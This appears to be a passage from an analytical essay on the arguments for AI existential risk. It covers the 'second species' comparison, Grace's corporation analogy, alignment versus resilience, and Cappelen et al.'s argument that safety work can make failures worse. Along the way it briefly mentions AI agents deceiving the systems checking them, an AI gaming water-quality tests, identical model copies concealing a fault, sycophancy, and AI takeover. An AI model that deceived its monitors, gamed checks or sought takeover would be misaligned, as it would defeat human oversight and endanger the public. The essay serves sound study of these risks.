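Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI and what power they give it, as Carlsmith's report points out. Developers choose the training data, test the model, look for warning signs inside it and decide what to connect it to. This control makes the fate of other apes a poor guide to ours. It also strengthens the case for safety research, because people need research to use that control well.

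People may not keep control of the machines they study. AI Impacts quotes a 2015 talk in which Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not switched humanity off. He said they had reasons to, but humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent machine could do this better. If he is right, people should do the research while they can still correct or stop the machines.

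*AI as Normal Technology* rejects the comparison more completely. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both utopian and dystopian visions of AI tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species", when it is better understood as a technology like electricity. Their alternative draws attention to the companies and governments that decide how to use AI, which the gorilla story leaves out. But some AI agents have already tried to deceive the systems checking them, which electricity cannot do.

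### Corporations and clever people

Grace tested the case for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual could, and seek power. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want. The same reasoning seems to imply that corporations will take control of the future and ruin it. They do cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity.

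A parody about clever people would be just as easy to write. They can lie more convincingly than the rest of us, so we can't trust their stated intentions. Reading makes them cleverer and therefore more dangerous, so a prudent government would restrict books. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the 1970s, did persecute people who wore glasses, because glasses suggested they could read.

The parody treats an ability to deceive as an intention to deceive. The Swedish conscripts with higher test scores had fewer convictions for violence, so this is a poor assumption about people. Anyone who calls a machine dangerous only because it is clever enough to fool us makes the same mistake.

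A defender of the argument has to explain why machines are more likely than clever people to have harmful aims. Experiments on emergent misalignment help with this, since they show that training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers didn't expect. The defender also has to explain why the restraints that work on corporations would not work on AI. Without these explanations, the argument would condemn clever people and corporations too.

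| Restraint | Clever person | Corporation | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs people to carry out plans | Yes | Yes, including its own staff | Less, as machines do more of the work |
| Responds to the threat of punishment | Usually | Usually, because its managers do | Uncertain |
| Speed | Human | Human or slower | Often much faster |
| Can make copies | No | Slowly, by hiring and training | Quickly, if it has the hardware |

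Grace mentions the first restraint as a possible reason why corporations have not destroyed the world. Suppose a company asks 100 employees to help hide a dangerous fault, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is only about 0.6%. If the company instead uses 100 copies of an AI model that all respond the same way, and the model has a 5% chance of reporting the fault, the chance that no copy reports it is 95%.

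With these additions, the argument applies to fewer AI systems but is easier to check. An AI that still needs thousands of people to run its power stations and repair its chips is restrained in much the same way as a corporation. If companies replace those people with machines, the restraint weakens, and anyone can observe the change. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could be confident that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

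Governments inspect corporations' factories, break up monopolies and sometimes send managers to prison, so the comparison with corporations does not show that we can leave AI alone.

### Reasons to study a danger

A comparison can give people a good reason to study a danger without showing how likely it is. Suppose a dam collapses, and another town has one of a similar design. The town's council thinks there is a 10% chance that its dam has the same fault. An inspection would cost £50,000 and reliably show whether it does, while a new dam would cost £20 million. If the council inspects first and rebuilds only if it finds the fault, it can expect to spend about £2 million. The collapse justifies inspecting the dam but not rebuilding it straight away, and it doesn't show that the dam will fail.

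The comparison with humans supports AI safety research in a similar way, though that research rarely gives such a clear answer. Ngo borrows another example from Russell. If we received a message from space saying that aliens would land within a century, we might doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility, but we would still work hard to prepare. Ngo adds that people who disagree about how seriously to take AI risk often disagree much less about how likely it is.

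Ngo does not think this reasoning would justify making AI safety a major priority if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%. Most safety researchers believe the chance is much higher. If it were that low, he thinks their arguments would probably contain basic confusions that they should sort out first.

The comparison helps even less in choosing a remedy. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, also described people and AI as two species that might fight for dominance. He concluded that our best hope was probably to merge with the machines, perhaps through electrodes in our brains or very close friendships with chatbots. Ngo, starting from a similar comparison, left full-time technical safety work to study whether the arguments were sound. Someone else could just as reasonably conclude that nobody should build the second species.

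### Alignment, resilience and avoiding agents

Alignment research tries to give AI systems the aims and behaviour that people intend. Work on resilience prepares society to withstand attacks and failures, whatever causes them. Bengio's approach avoids giving the most capable systems aims. The example of the AI at the waterworks shows how the three differ.

| Problem | Alignment | Resilience | Avoiding agents |
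|---|---|---|---|
| The AI discovers the afternoon trick | Its aims include residents' health, so it doesn't use the trick | The laboratory takes samples at random times and notices | It has no aim that would favour the trick |
| An intruder asks which settings would poison the most people | It may refuse to answer | A physical limit on the dose reduces the harm | It may answer accurately |
| A manager orders dangerous savings | It may obey or refuse, depending on whose aims it follows | Independent inspectors may stop the manager | It may predict the harm, but the manager can ignore it |

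Ricón is at least as optimistic about resilience as about making AI safe, because he thinks nobody will ever be able to prove a particular system safe. He recommends better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and cooperation among the owners of large computing centres. He also suggests practising for an attempted AI takeover in great detail, as armies do for wars.

Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed the essay, compared this to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller barriers beside the road, when fixing the cars should cost much less. Ricón agreed that, all else equal, it is cheaper to make one system safe than to adapt everything around it, as aircraft safety shows. But some people will use AI to do harm even if careful developers know how to make it safe. And if the world is so fragile that a misaligned AI could take it over, an aligned AI could do so for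 an owner who wanted power.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also treat alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. The need for resilience is growing as organisations come to depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that its use is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

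Resilience has the advantage that we don't have to decide whether an AI is more like an unstable person, a new species or a faulty machine. Random water samples would reveal a dishonest manager, a stuck sensor or a badly trained AI. But resilience offers the least protection in the situation that worries Russell and Ngo most, in which machines become much more capable than the people defending against them and might find weaknesses that nobody had thought to repair.

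Alignment would still protect people in that situation if it worked, but philosophers disagree about whether to count on it. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about what they call the alignment survival story, in which AI becomes extremely powerful but spares humanity because people have aligned it with human values. One of their worries is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. Rory Svarc objects that they have not shown that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

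Avoiding agents would remove Ngo's second premise, the one he was least sure of, and a developer could do this without first working out how to choose good goals. But the second species argument concerns every powerful AI, so one developer's restraint protects people only if other developers do the same or if the safe system helps to control the unsafe ones. Other developers have little reason to avoid agents while customers pay for them.

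The three approaches can support one another. A predictor without aims could check an agent's work, and random sampling could catch what both missed. How to divide the money among the three depends on what each can achieve. Researchers have to find that out by studying machines, because they can't learn it from the comparison with humans.

### The argument that safety work makes things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety research could be harmful even if AI is as dangerous as its critics fear. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a minor injury into a fatal one.

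Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They do not object to safety measures in general. For example, sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't create more powerful burglars.

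To see how much the premises require, suppose that the number of deaths a failure would cause grows tenfold each year. Without safety measures, AI fails in the first year and kills 10,000 people. With them, it fails in the third year and kills a million.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. In this example, the measures would have to reduce the chance of failure from 100% to below 1% to bring expected deaths below 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so much. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and equipment. Safety also requires increasing precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. AI could help with safety, but the same progress would make it more dangerous, and even a brief period in which the danger outpaced the safeguards could be enough for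 a disaster.

Another reply is to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. If better defences prevented 99% of the deaths in the third year, the toll would be 10,000 again. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures such as developing antiviral drugs. They also accept that it could be a good idea to fix handles to the cliff for the climber to grab as she fell. But they expect large disasters to be very hard to contain, and worry that some of these measures would also delay the first failure until AI was more powerful.

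A third reply is that the first failure may not be the last. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but we should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that AI is a similar case, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent the later ones.

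In the tenfold example, the answer depends on how people would react to the first-year failure. If everyone stopped after it, 10,000 people would die. If developers carried on and had further failures in the second and third years, 1.11 million people would die, which is more than the million who would die with the safety measures. Companies kept releasing more powerful agents after the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody died in that attack, so their response is weak evidence of how they would react to a disaster.

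Readers on an online forum questioned the third premise. One objected that many people worried about AI mainly want to pause its development, which is more like asking the climber to come down than giving her chalk. Another accepted that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods, but noted that companies seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising methods. If companies will go just as far without alignment methods, the methods don't make a failure any worse.

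The argument therefore applies better to some kinds of safety research than to others. Training models on people's ratings made chatbots more helpful and obedient but also much easier to sell, so it probably encouraged companies to build more powerful ones. A test that reveals a fault before release may have the opposite effect. If OpenAI had tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, for example, it might have released the update later or not at all.
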